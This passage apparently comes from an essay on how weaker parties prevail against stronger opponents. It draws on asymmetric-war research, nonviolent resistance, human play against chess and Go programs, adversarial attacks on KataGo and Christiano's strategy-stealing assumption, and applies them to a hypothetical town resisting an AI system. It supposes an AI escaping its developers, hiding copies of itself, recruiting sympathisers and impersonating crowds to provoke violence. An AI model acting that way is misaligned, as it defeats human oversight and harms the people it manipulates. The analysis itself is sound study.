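Arreguín-Toft, a political scientist, wanted to know how weak states and rebels sometimes beat much stronger opponents. He used the Correlates of War data set, a standard catalogue of wars, for the years 1800 to 1998. He multiplied each side's population by the size of its armed forces, then halved the stronger side's figure because strong states usually have commitments elsewhere. He kept the wars in which the halved figure was still at least five times the weaker side's. This left 197 wars, including Vietnam, where he put the ratio at about 53 to 1.

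The weaker side won nearly 30% of the wars Arreguín-Toft studied. Its share of wins grew from about one in eight before 1850 to about half after 1950. These figures slightly overstate the weaker side's success, because Arreguín-Toft counted stalemates and unfinished wars as losses for the stronger side.

He then sorted the strategies into two approaches. A direct approach attacks the opponent's capacity to fight, usually by destroying its army, while an indirect approach attacks its will to fight. Guerrillas take the indirect approach by avoiding pitched battles and wearing the opponent down. Strong states take it through what he calls barbarism, the systematic violation of the laws of war, which includes murdering civilians and bombing targets of no military value. The stronger side won 76% of the wars in which both sides took the same approach, but the weaker side won 63% of those in which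 they took opposite approaches. Wars of the second kind also lasted longer, averaging 4.9 years against 2.7.

His list has 168 wars with a known outcome and known approaches, and the sides took opposite approaches in only 22 of them. By his way of counting, the weaker side won 14 of those 22 wars and 35 of the other 146. Fighting differently therefore went with much better odds, but most of the weaker sides' wins came in wars where both sides used the same approach. Japan won such a war against Russia in 1905, the one Fearon discussed, and Israel won another against its Arab neighbours in 1967.

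These two cases also point to a gap in the measure, which counts resources (population and soldiers) but not capability. It classes Israel as the weaker side, although Israel's forces achieved far more with what they had. A human party facing an AI system might be in the reverse position, with more resources and less capability.

There are other reasons for caution. Arreguín-Toft had to give each war a single label, even when strategies changed or several ran at once. He writes that he coded the Vietnam War as opposite-approach but lists it as same-approach, though moving it would barely change the percentages. He also accepts that the statistics show only a correlation. Weak parties may be more likely to choose guerrilla war when they have mountains to hide in and villagers who will feed them, and these would help them whatever strategy they chose.

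### How an opposite approach blunts superior power

When two armies meet in open battle, the stronger side's advantage directly affects the result. Guerrillas avoid open battle, which leaves much of the stronger army's firepower without a good target. When that army fires anyway, it tends to kill civilians, and their relatives join the resistance. Similarly, when a strong state bombs an opponent that is defending itself conventionally, the bombs fall on the population instead of the leaders, and people often become more determined, as Londoners did in the Second World War.

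The weaker side then wins mainly by prolonging the war. Leaders of a much stronger state expect to win quickly, and usually say so. As the war drags on, they have to commit more forces or look incompetent, and either way pressure grows at home to give up.

Arreguín-Toft finds all four combinations of approaches in the American war in Vietnam.

| American method | Vietnamese method | Approaches | Who did better |
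|---|---|---|---|
| Bombing the North (Rolling Thunder, 1965–68) | Fighter aircraft, radar and missiles | Opposite | North Vietnam |
| Pitched battles | Pitched battles | Same (direct) | United States |
| Search and destroy missions | Guerrilla war in the South | Opposite | The guerrillas |
| Assassinating guerrilla leaders (the Phoenix programme) | Guerrilla war in the South | Same (indirect) | United States |

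The pattern fits Arreguín-Toft's theory, although he divided up the war and labelled the parts himself. North Vietnam also adapted after losing a series of pitched battles. Its units began moving so close to American troops that the Americans could not safely call in air strikes or artillery, and its leaders put more resources into the guerrilla campaign. Arreguín-Toft judges that American forces had defeated the North militarily by 1969. Its leaders cut back their operations and waited for American public opinion to end the war, and the United States withdrew in 1973.

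A strong state could prevent much of this by matching its opponent's approach. Arreguín-Toft thinks that every strategy has an ideal counterstrategy, and that a side able to predict its opponent's strategy can greatly improve its chances by choosing that counterstrategy. Strong states often fail to match their opponents because troops, equipment and training are built to work together and take years to replace. The US Army had prepared for a land war in Europe, and most of it never accepted the demands of fighting guerrillas. The weaker side's advantage therefore depended on its opponent being slow to change.

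### Copying other weak parties

A party that wants to fight differently from its rival can copy another party's methods. Arreguín-Toft accepts Waltz's point that competitors imitate success, but argues that after 1945 they imitated different models in different regions. The United States, its European allies and the Soviet Union built fast mechanised forces modelled on the German blitzkrieg. Mao Zedong's long guerrilla war in China became the model for rebels in Algeria, Vietnam, the Philippines, Cuba and Malaya, and to a large extent for the mujahideen in Afghanistan. Mao's side had succeeded after starting out as weak as these rebels were.

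Arreguín-Toft uses this to explain why weak parties have won more often over time. As the two traditions spread, they met more often, and the share of unequal wars with opposite approaches rose from 5.9% before 1850 to 22.2% after 1950. This can explain only a small part of the change. The weaker side's chance of winning is about 40 percentage points higher in opposite-approach wars, so a 16-point rise in the share of such wars should raise its overall success rate by only six or seven points, but that rate rose by about 40. He mentions two rival theories, the spread of modern small arms and the rise of nationalism.

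People opposing an AI system have fewer examples to follow. No human group has yet won a long contest against a much more capable system. The closest successes came from players who found exploitable weaknesses in game-playing machines. Until there are better examples, people may copy methods that worked against a different kind of opponent.

### What guerrilla war requires and costs

Guerrillas need somewhere to hide, such as a forest or the territory of a friendly state, and people who will supply them with food, information and recruits. The Russian empire spent almost thirty years trying to conquer the Murids, Muslim tribes of the Caucasus who struck its columns and vanished into the beech forests of Chechnya. The Russians eventually cut the forests down, brought up heavy artillery and destroyed the mountain strongholds, and resistance soon collapsed.

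Guerrilla warfare puts the weaker side's own people at great risk even when these conditions hold. Guerrillas can't defend fixed places, so they leave their farms, towns and families in the enemy's hands and depend on the enemy's restraint. In March 1900, after the British had captured the first Boer capital, the Boer commanders were closely divided over whether to surrender. According to Arreguín-Toft, faith in British civility persuaded them to fight on as guerrillas. The British put Boer civilians in concentration camps, where as many as 28,000 women and children died, more than all the combatants killed on both sides.

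Not every party will accept this sacrifice. After their defeat at Sedan in 1870, the French considered fighting on as guerrillas, and they had places to hide and a population that would have supported them. But they surrendered when they were threatened with the loss of Paris.

The town would have to give up much of what it is fighting for while this kind of resistance lasted. A council that meets in public at a known address can't hide, so it would have to break into small groups that kept secrets from residents and from each other, and it would probably have to suspend elections. Fighting in the opposite way to its rival could change the town's organisation as much as copying the rival would.

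Barbarism makes it harder for a strong side to govern afterwards. French forces used torture to win the Battle of Algiers in 1957, but news of the torture strengthened opposition in France and resistance in Algeria, and France gave up the country within five years. An opponent that wanted only the land would have less reason to worry about such a backlash.

### Resolve and the blended middle

*Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars* (Mack, 1975) had already offered a different explanation, based on how much each side cares. It argues that the weaker side is fighting for its survival and the stronger side is not. For the stronger side, the war therefore does not automatically take priority over other social, political and economic aims, and it takes resources from them. Without a quick victory, the public or rival members of the elite eventually force the leaders to stop.

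Arreguín-Toft objects that power is a poor guide to resolve. Britain fought hard against two tiny Boer republics because it believed the route to India, and so the empire, depended on southern Africa. American leaders came to see South Vietnam as a test of their credibility everywhere. Mack's theory also does not explain why some unequal wars end quickly, or why weak parties have won more often over time even though the gap in power has not shrunk. Arreguín-Toft keeps Mack's idea that strong states are politically vulnerable, but thinks this vulnerability matters only when victory takes longer than expected. Both explanations can hold for Vietnam, where the North cared enough to wait and had a strategy that made waiting possible.

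The division into direct and indirect approaches may be too neat. Biddle argues in *Nonstate Warfare* (2021) that most warfare for at least a century has been in a "blended middle" between conventional and guerrilla methods. His cases include the Vietcong and armed groups in Lebanon, Iraq, Somalia and Croatia. In his theory, as New Books Network's *Nonstate Warfare* summarises it, where a group fights on this spectrum depends on how much its leaders think is at stake and how strong its institutions are. Groups with more at stake and stronger institutions fight more like regular armies. Maher, reviewing the book in *Land Power Library*, gives the example of Islamic State, which used blitzkrieg tactics that matched the ideals of Western armies and also set up a government and social services.

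If Biddle is right, the pressure Waltz describes for rivals to become alike also acts on irregular forces, and a group that believes its survival is at stake may fight more conventionally just when that would suit its opponent. People who thought an AI system threatened their survival might be drawn towards central command and open confrontation. Strong institutions would make this easier, so people in a well-run town might be more tempted than those in a disorganised one.

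### Withdrawing cooperation

Weak parties can also fight without weapons. Nonviolent resistance, which includes strikes, boycotts, protests and refusals to obey, targets the cooperation a ruler usually depends on. A ruler needs soldiers to follow orders, officials to process papers and workers to turn up. If enough of them stop, the ruler loses power even without a military defeat.

In *Why Civil Resistance Works*, Stephan and Chenoweth compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns from 1900 to 2006, nearly all of which aimed to remove a regime, end an occupation or secede. They counted a campaign as a success if it achieved its stated aim within two years of ending and had a discernible effect on the outcome. Of the major nonviolent campaigns, 53% succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones. Among campaigns that faced a violent crackdown, nonviolent ones were more than six times as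 likely to succeed fully as violent ones.

Stephan and Chenoweth give two main reasons. Nonviolent campaigns attract more people, partly because there are fewer physical and moral barriers to joining. Attacks on unarmed people are also harder to justify and more likely to turn a regime's own supporters against it. Their evidence for the second reason is mixed. Defections by the security forces more than quadrupled the chances of success, but nonviolent methods did not make defections significantly more likely. Stephan and Chenoweth suggest that civilians and officials can change sides even when soldiers do not, as in many of the European revolutions of 1989.

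The comparison may make nonviolence look more effective than it is, because a campaign that the authorities crush in its first week may never enter the data. Stephan and Chenoweth call this the study's main limitation, and they asked experts to help find failed campaigns they had missed.

Success rates have since fallen. Chenoweth (2020), in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, extended the data to 2019 and found similar long-run rates, 51% for nonviolent campaigns and 26% for violent ones. But fewer than 34% of the nonviolent campaigns since 2010 had succeeded, and only 8% of the violent ones. *Updating nonviolent campaigns*, which uses another version of the data, dates the decline to 2001 and finds that nonviolent campaigns suffer far fewer deaths per head. Harvard's Ash Center, on its *Nonviolent Action Lab* page, puts the defeat rate of mass movements for democracy since 2010 at about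 90%. This is much worse than Chenoweth's figure, possibly because it covers a different set of movements.

Chenoweth mostly blames changes in the campaigns. Average peak participation fell from 2.7% of the population in the 1990s to 1.3% after 2010. Organisers relied more on demonstrations, which are easy to call at short notice, and less on strikes, which do more economic damage. Organising online made crowds easier to gather but also easier for the authorities to watch. The share of nonviolent movements with a violent fringe rose from about a third to more than half, and such movements tend to do worse.

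Governments sometimes infiltrate a movement to provoke that violence. In Arreguín-Toft's terms, they are trying to get both sides to use the same approach. A movement that copies its opponent's methods may be doing what the opponent wants. An AI system that could pose convincingly as thousands of angry supporters would be well suited to this kind of provocation.

The choice of method also seems to affect what the winners become. Chenoweth reports that lasting democracy was more likely after nonviolent campaigns than after civil wars. Countries where people can organise peacefully may have had better prospects to begin with, so the method may not explain the whole difference. Still, this is some of the most direct evidence that a weaker party can fight in a way that leaves its aims intact, and it supports using methods very unlike the ruler's.

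### Would these advantages hold against an AI system?

By Arreguín-Toft's measure, an AI system would be weaker than humanity because it has no population and no soldiers. Early in a contest, the measure may be right. A system that had escaped its developers' control with little money or hardware might do best by hiding copies of itself, avoiding open confrontation and winning human sympathisers. People would then be in the position of the US Army in Vietnam, with overwhelming resources but a poor idea of where to aim them. The lessons for weak human parties apply once the system has gained enough resources to be the stronger side, or is so capable that its small resources hardly matter.

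Weak parties have often relied on the stronger side's public getting tired. A company or government using the system has shareholders or voters who may lose patience. A system acting for itself has no public and may have nothing like fatigue. But if the town's lawsuits and boycotts reduced port traffic by more than the town's land would add, a system trying to increase traffic would have a reason to leave the town alone. This depends on how much damage the town can do, whereas North Vietnam relied on how long it could hold out. Delay would probably help the system. Opposite-approach wars last five years on average, and a system that kept improving would be a much stronger opponent by then.

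Mack's argument applies only partly to AI systems. A system with a single goal has no schools or pensions to fund alongside the war. But it may have other opponents, and the resources it uses on one town are unavailable for the next.

An AI system's need for human labour is a more promising source of leverage, at least for a time. In February 2020, hospital workers in Hong Kong went on strike to demand that the government close the border with mainland China, and the government shut all but three of the checkpoints. Dockers and electricians could put similar pressure on a system that runs a port and a power grid, as long as it could not replace them. Their leverage would shrink as it automated their jobs. The system's copies might do the work that soldiers and officials do for a dictator, and copies that share its goals would have no reason to defect. It could also negotiate with every striker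 separately at the same time.

Restraint is harder to count on. Guerrillas depend on their enemy not doing everything it could to their families, and the Boers misjudged how far the British would go. A system might hold back because its training gave it some scruples, because it feared other governments or because it needed people to work for it. If it stopped needing workers, the town would lose the strikers' leverage and could lose the system's restraint at the same time.

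The weaker side also needs the stronger side's blind spot to last. Strong states have been slow to fix theirs, but they do learn. The United States developed the Phoenix programme during the Vietnam War, and Chenoweth thinks governments have become better at anticipating and dividing nonviolent movements. A software system might adapt in days, because it would not have to retrain an army or overcome the traditions of its officers. It might still fail to recognise a weakness that its opponents could see. But if it predicts people better than they predict it, it is more likely than any human army to choose the right counterstrategy. This matters because the advantage of fighting differently comes largely from opponents choosing the wrong one.

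Forests also offer little sanctuary from an opponent that can watch from the air and read every message sent over a network. The weaker side might instead rely on meeting in person and keeping records on paper, which is slow and limits how many people can take part.

The town's best option may be one of the least warlike, which is for residents to agree not to sell the system land and water. The system depends on these sales, and residents could refuse them while keeping their council, their open meetings and their homes. They would have to act before the system owned enough to manage without them, and then stay united while it offered each household the price it would find hardest to refuse.

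## How people changed their play against stronger machines at chess and Go

In chess and Go, the rules fix the goal. Players who face a stronger machine still want to win, so they change their method, and the game records show exactly how they played. In a war, people's goals can change along with how they fight, and it is hard to separate the two changes afterwards.

### Kasparov against Deep Blue

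Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, played two six-game matches against IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue, winning the first 4–2 in February 1996 and losing the second 3½–2½ in May 1997. He had easily beaten an earlier version of the machine in 1989, as Schaeffer and Plaat recall in *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*.

Chess programs of the 1990s were very good at calculating exact sequences of moves but poor at long-term planning. They also started each game from an opening book, a stored collection of moves that strong players had tested. Their human opponents developed anti-computer tactics: they left the book early and slowly built an advantage that lay too many moves ahead for the program to calculate. In the last game of Garry Kasparov's 1996 match against Deep Blue, these tactics left the program with its pieces crammed into a corner and no useful moves.

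Kasparov relied on such tactics much more in 1997. The year before, he had played the sharp Sicilian Defence in two of his three games as Black, but he never used it in the rematch. He won the first game after a quiet opening. Just before the second, according to Khodarkovsky and Shamkovich in *A new era*, he chose a variation that the computer would not find in its database. This did not work as planned because Deep Blue also had an "extended book", which scored moves using 700,000 grandmaster games and guided it until move 19.

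Later in that game, Deep Blue passed up a chance to win two pawns and made a quiet move that left Kasparov with no counterplay. He thought the move was too sophisticated for a computer and accused IBM of cheating. He also resigned in a position that analysts soon found he could have drawn. If he had drawn it and the other results had stayed the same, the match would have ended 3–3. Keene (1997) argued in *How Kasparov lost* that Kasparov defeated himself because the machine's calculating ability overawed him.

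Kasparov had the better position in each of the next three games but drew them all. He opened the third game with a move that masters rarely play. Nunn notes that he kept to his "anti-computer opening strategy" in the fourth. He ran short of time in that game and may have missed a win. He missed a win in the fifth.

In the deciding game of his 1997 match against Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov chose a line of the Caro-Kann Defence that allowed a well-known knight sacrifice. He later said he had not expected a computer to give up a knight without a concrete gain. Deep Blue made the sacrifice, and Kasparov resigned after 19 moves. Some commentators suspect instead that he played two moves in the wrong order under stress.

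Kasparov's unusual openings probably did not lose him the match, since they brought him one win and several good positions. If his own account of the last game is right, he lost because he had an outdated idea of how computers play and relied on a weakness that Deep Blue no longer had, at least in that position. Six games are too few to show how he would have done with his normal openings.

Vladimir Kramnik, the next world champion to try, had more success with similar methods. In 2002 he won two early games against the program Deep Fritz by playing conservatively for a long-term advantage. He later lost one game through a blunder and another after sacrificing a piece to attack, which is risky against computers because they defend well. The match ended in a 4–4 draw.

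The capability gap in these matches was small. Kasparov has since said that he now thinks less of both his own play and Deep Blue's, and modern programs are far stronger.

### How much extra material makes up for the gap

Humans can still get an even game against the best chess programs if the program starts with fewer pieces. These "odds" games come close to measuring how large an advantage in resources (pieces) offsets a gap in capability (skill in using them).

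Until recently, strong players could compete with chess programs if given quite small advantages, known as odds, such as the program starting without one of its pieces. *Search-contempt*, a 2025 paper, reports that before 2023 even the top programs could not consistently beat players rated over 2000, the level of a strong club player, when giving odds. In *Knight Slays Dragon*, Smerdon describes convincingly winning a match against the program Komodo, which started each game without a knight.

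The open-source program Leela Chess Zero has since become much harder to beat at odds, after its developers trained special versions for such games.

| Opponent | Leela starts without | Time for each player | Leela's wins / draws / losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman | a knight | 15 minutes, plus 10 seconds a move | 14 / 2 / 2 |
| Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players | a rook | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 7 / 5 / 2 |
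| Grandmasters in the world's top 50 | a rook | mostly 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 39 / 11 / 9 |
| Players in Jerusalem with an average rating of 2166 | a rook | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 18 / 8 / 5 |

*Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (Leela Chess Zero, 2024) reports the first result and contrasts it with Komodo's record of 3 wins, 8 draws and 10 losses in three such matches against grandmasters. Kaufman reports the second in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* and adds that Nakamura had expected the larger handicap to help him more. Nakamura had already lost 14–2 to Leela when it started without a knight.

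Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) estimates the handicap a human would now need for a fair match in slow games. A player rated about 2400, the level of an international master, would need an extra rook, and a strong grandmaster, rated about 2600, would need an extra knight. Even with an extra rook, the players in Jerusalem had to play almost perfectly to win. Nobody won a game with an accuracy score below 97%, and some players lost with scores of 90–92%.

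In rook-odds games, Leela performed about 600 rating points better when its opponents had three minutes than when they had ninety, so an extra rook is worth much more to a player who has time to use it. The town from the earlier example might likewise gain more from a rule that slowed all land sales to the speed of its council's decisions than from a larger budget.

Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (March 2026) described a still larger handicap. Leela gave up its queen, the strongest piece, for only a knight, and the organiser offered $300 to the first strong player to finish ahead over a series of fast games. Several grandmasters failed before Jeffery Xiong won 20–14 overall, despite losing on the first day. He thought his many games against another Leela odds program had helped.

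People have used the extra material in different ways. The winners in Jerusalem simplified the position until their advantage was decisive. *Beating Leela Knight Odds With A Gambit By Paul Morphy* describes a player using a 250-year-old opening line, the kind of well-known theory that Kasparov had tried to avoid.

The program also had to change its methods, since it started these games with less material. With the usual search method, Leela played better at odds as it examined more positions, but only up to a point, after which it began to play more like ordinary top programs, which do worse at odds. A new search method, *Search-contempt* (2025), added about 150 rating points against humans online. Leela typically keeps positions complicated or closed until its opponent makes a mistake. In a game that Sadler annotated, it even exchanged pieces while behind, because this left the opponent's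 remaining pieces less active.

A more capable side can get much more out of a poor position than its opponents expect. People who judged an AI system only by its money and hardware would be making the same mistake as a chess player who feels safe against a stronger opponent because they are a rook ahead.

### Professional Go after AlphaGo

Go professionals, by contrast, have mostly learned from machines instead of trying to beat them. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo defeated Lee Sedol, a former world champion. Strong programs became publicly available in 2017, and professionals began studying with them.

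In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), Shin, Kim and colleagues examined more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. They used KataGo, a superhuman Go program, to estimate how much each move reduced the player's chance of winning compared with the program's own choice. A move that didn't reduce the chance of winning scored 100, and one that reduced it by three percentage points scored 97.

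Go players' decision quality changed little for 66 years and then rose sharply after AlphaGo. To see where the improvement came from, Shin and colleagues identified the novel move in each game, the first to produce a sequence not previously seen in the records, and compared these moves with the rest, allowing for differences between players and stages of the game. After AlphaGo, ordinary moves improved by about 0.60 percentage points and novel moves by about 1.11. Novel moves had been about 0.61 points worse than ordinary moves before AlphaGo, and this gap shrank to 0.09. Players also began leaving known sequences earlier in the game.

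Some of the improvement was copying. Brinkmann and colleagues (2022), in *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, describe a steep rise since 2017 in how often human moves match those of a program like AlphaGo's successor. But Shin and colleagues found several signs that players had not simply memorised moves:

- Moves that differed from KataGo's first choice, about 60% of the total, also improved.
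- Moves 21 to 50 improved, although 99% of games had left all known sequences by move 21.
- Players replied better when an opponent departed from the program's preferred line, where a memorised sequence would no longer help.
- Adding 600,000 moves from games between programs to the earlier records hardly changed the rise in novelty.

These tests count against rote copying, but players could still have emulated the machines in a more useful way, by taking general ideas from them and applying those ideas in new positions. KataGo also did the grading, so players who learned to judge positions as it does would score well even where it was wrong.

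A natural experiment in South Korea provides better evidence that the programs caused the improvement. According to *Computers and chess masters*, Go players in the army without access to the new programs did not improve significantly, while players with access did. The review also reports that younger players gained more than older ones.

This learning helped professionals against each other, but the best programs remained much stronger than any human. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* gives AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo, a rating of 5,185, while no human has passed 3,900. By the standard rating formula, a player at 3,900 would win about one game in 1,600 against it. The programs also improved faster than the professionals did. Gobet and Sala (2019), in *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity*, note that a version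 of AlphaGo beat the world's top player, Ke Jie, 3–0 in 2017. A few months later, AlphaGo Zero beat that version 89–11.

A weaker party may therefore benefit from copying a stronger rival, but not enough to win. The town could learn to value land much better by studying the system's offers, and so get better prices, but still lose every auction.

### A strategy that beat KataGo

Professionals studied with KataGo for years without discovering that it had a serious weakness. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) found one, described in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, by training a second program to beat a fixed copy of KataGo over many games. The second program could check what KataGo's network would play in any position but could not see the network's internal workings.

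The first attacker won by getting KataGo to end the game too early. It worked only when KataGo used little or no search, and one extra rule stopped it completely. The team then trained another attacker against the repaired program. This one gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones that is in danger of capture. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only a move before it loses the ring.

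The second attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, even though it plays Go poorly and loses to human amateurs. It still won 72% when KataGo searched ten million positions before each move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer. Training the attacker took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, studied the attacker's games and learned to use its strategy without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start. With that advantage, a human professional would almost never lose. Other people have since used similar attacks against several other strong Go programs.

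The attack on KataGo is an extreme case of the opposite approach that Arreguín-Toft found in war. The attacker avoids a normal contest of skill, which makes most of KataGo's ability irrelevant. The attack also shows that a capability gap measured against ordinary opponents may not hold against someone who knows the program's weaknesses. A discussion titled *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* questions whether such programs should be called superhuman at all.

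### Attempts to repair the weakness

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started a small share of its training games from positions where the attack was already under way. The old attacker soon lost almost every game, but Wang and colleagues trained it further until it was winning again. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of this repair and two other ideas. One was to alternate attack and repair for nine rounds, and the other was to rebuild a Go program around a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case the original type was causing the weakness.

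| Program under attack | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo in 2022, before the repairs | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo in May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo in December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo in May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Version after nine rounds of attack and repair | 65,536 | 42% |
| Program with a different type of network | 65,536 | 78% |

The attackers differ from row to row, so the table does not show a steady trend, but every repaired program in it still lost a large share of its games to an attacker trained to beat it. The repairs helped somewhat. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research, reports that the attacker in the December 2023 row won only 27% of games when KataGo searched 65,536 positions. A few months later, after KataGo had trained on that attack too, a new attacker won 56% of games at the same search level.

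The evidence suggests that KataGo has more than one or two isolated faults, but not a great many undiscovered ones. Most of the reliable attacks were variations on the ring, which a human can easily learn to defend against, but Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated one in which KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason. They think that defending against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program safe, since each known attack takes few resources to counter. Their tests end with the May 2024 version of KataGo, so they do not show how well later versions would resist attack.

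### Advantages that players had over people in a real contest

KataGo did not learn from its defeats during a match, so the same trick would work for Pelrine in game after game until the developers trained a new version. They began the first repair within weeks of the research becoming public. Against an AI system that updated itself after each loss, an opponent might be able to use a weakness only once.

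Losing also did little harm. Xiong lost on his first day and kept playing, and the KataGo attackers lost huge numbers of games while learning. The researchers had a copy of their opponent to practise on. A town resisting the system that runs its port could not try a hundred methods and have its land and water restored after each failure.

The rules limit what a stronger opponent can do. Chess and Go programs have to wait their turn, which removes much of the advantage of speed. They can't use money or threats against the player, or persuade the player to want to lose. The rules also keep the goal fixed. These games therefore show that people can change their methods a great deal without changing their aims, but they can't show whether a long struggle would change those aims. The attack on KataGo does show how a method can conflict with a restraint, because someone who cared about playing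 good Go for its own sake would have to give that up to use it.

People needed a machine to find KataGo's main weakness, though they could understand and use the strategy afterwards. KataGo had been public since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness before their program found it. A town looking for a similar weakness in its opponent would probably need an AI system of its own, and would then have to decide how far to trust it.

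## Copying a rival's strategy while keeping one's own goal

A town that used its own AI system to look for weaknesses in its opponent would already be copying some of the opponent's methods. In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano explored whether people could copy an unaligned AI's strategy completely while keeping their original goals. He assumed that for any strategy such an AI could use to influence the long-run future, there is a similar one that would give a similarly sized group of people about as much flexible influence, meaning influence they can decide later how to use, as they can with money.

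The term "strategy stealing" comes from game theory. In noughts and crosses, for example, an extra mark on the board never hurts the player who has it. Suppose the second player had a strategy that always won. The first player could put a mark anywhere and then use that same strategy, as if going second. Both players would then be certain to win, which is impossible, so the second player has no such strategy. The first player doesn't need to watch and imitate the second, because the strategy is available to both.

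### From 99% of the resources to 99% of the influence

Suppose people control 99% of the world's resources and an unaligned AI controls 1%. The people divide into 99 groups with 1% each, and each group is as good at gaining influence as the AI. The hundred parties then differ only in what they want, so each can expect 1% of the influence over the future, and the human groups can expect 99% between them.

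The proof behind this argument is in Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games*. In Taylor's games, each player chooses an action and receives a share of a fixed total. The games are symmetric, so players who swapped actions would also swap shares. Taylor proved that, for any whole number k greater than 1, a coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players can expect at least (k − 1)/k of the total if it knows how its opponents choose their actions. The coalition splits into k − 1 groups, each the size of the opposing side, and every group chooses its actions with the same probabilities as the opponents. Each group then expects the same share as the opponents, who therefore can't expect more than 1/k. Setting k to 100 gives Christiano's 99 groups.

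The guarantee holds only for majorities, and the guaranteed share rises in steps as the coalition grows. A coalition with three quarters of the players can expect three quarters of the total, but one with just under two thirds can be sure of only half. A minority may get almost nothing. In one of Taylor's examples, each player picks a number from a long list, and everyone who picked the same number as the majority shares the prize. A majority that secretly agrees on a random number takes nearly everything, because outsiders can only guess.

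The hypothetical split into 99 groups shows what people could get without coordinating any better than the AI does. Humanity would not have to split in practice, and a united majority may have better options.

The argument depends heavily on each group being as effective as the AI. It assumes that people have far more resources and that the capability gap has closed, presumably because they have their own AI systems that are as good as their opponent's and do what people want. That assumption doesn't hold for a town council that has only its lawyers to oppose the system running the port.

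Taylor also points out that the best action depends on a party's circumstances. The port system may gain most by buying the land next to its docks, but 99 other parties can't all buy it too. So a party would have to copy its rival's way of turning circumstances into a plan, and it is not obvious how to work this out from what the rival does.

### Why the goal could stay the same

In Christiano's picture, an aligned AI can gather money exactly as an unaligned one would, but put it in a different bank account. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic on the character of its AI models, gives a similar example in his talk *Can goodness compete?* (2025). A utilitarian, who wants as much wellbeing as possible, competes with an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible. Both do the same things to win resources and differ only in what they make at the end.

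Carlsmith separates the labour in a contest from the values that direct it and from what those values are about. When parents hire a security guard to protect their children, the guard does the work, the parents' concern directs it, and the children are what the parents care about. The parents don't have to be as tough as a burglar, even if the guard does. If AI systems did the competing, people might similarly stay as they were. Carlsmith finds this picture strange in several ways, but asks what could still go wrong if it were true.

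People would need flexible influence because, as Christiano says, they don't yet know what they want in the long run. An AI with a fixed goal can plan for that goal directly. People who did the same might commit to something they would later regret, so they would do better to acquire resources that are useful for many purposes. A town that didn't know whether it wanted a school or a stadium would put off the decision, keep a cash reserve and buy land without restrictions on its use. The assumption is that any good plan for achieving a particular end can be turned into a plan for keeping options open that is nearly as good.

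Some strategies work only for the larger side. A party that prefers to do business with people who share its values gives those people more influence. A majority can copy this strategy from a minority, but a minority that copies it has fewer partners to choose from.

### Eleven ways the copying could fail

Christiano lists eleven ways that copying a rival's strategy could fail. Some would leave people unable to copy it, some would require them to give up too much of what they value to copy it, and some would change what they want.

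| Possible failure | Effect on people | Christiano's view in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows how to align a highly capable AI | Unable to copy | The most important failure |
| Institutions pursue aims of their own | Unable to copy | A real problem, but smaller than AI alignment |
| Rivals coordinate better | Unable to copy | Probably not a big problem |
| Humans are physically fragile | Copying costs too much | A big extra liability |
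| Rivals make threats when bargaining | Copying costs too much | Could be a big deal |
| Rivals are more reckless | Copying costs too much | Probably not a big deal |
| People care about other things, including how they win | Copying costs too much | Mostly small, but he was not confident |
| Rivals persuade the people an aligned AI serves | Goals change | Could be a huge liability |
| Some values are easier to argue for than others | Goals change | More important than fragility, because it matters before AI is powerful |
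| Values drift from one generation to the next | Goals change | Important in the past, but not a great worry |
| Much of our influence is over simulated civilisations | Unclear | No obvious reason for copying to fail |

In an extreme alignment failure, every highly capable AI would end up wanting paperclips, whatever its makers intended. Building one would then be an excellent plan for someone who wanted paperclips and useless to anyone else. Institutions could create a similar problem. If large organisations work best when they pursue short-term metrics, people who care about something harder to measure will have weaker organisations. Christiano was less worried about this because institutions are not very good at pursuing aims of their own. A company with 10,000 employees may be much smarter than any one person, but it uses most of its influence to pay wages and dividends, which people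 want.

Better coordination is a subtler advantage. AI systems with simple, explicit goals might agree on a compromise between those goals and act as one. People who haven't decided what they want can't write down such a compromise, so they need some way of governing what they hold in common. Christiano's suggestions include sharing out the proceeds, voting to overrule certain uses, and holding a lottery for control of the pooled resources. In a lottery, a group that puts in 1% gets a 1% chance of controlling everything, so its expected influence stays the same. This would suit a group that cares only about expected influence, but the town's residents want to run their own affairs and would gain little from a small chance of running everyone else's.

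Threats are one strategy that people could copy only with terrible consequences. Suppose 99% of agents want one thing and 1% want another, and the minority threatens to destroy the world unless it gets half of everything. The majority can't usefully make the same threat. Taylor's theorem doesn't cover this case because it applies to games in which the shares always add up to the same total, so no player can destroy any of that total. Lukas Finnveden, commenting on Christiano's post, traced several of the failures to this difference.

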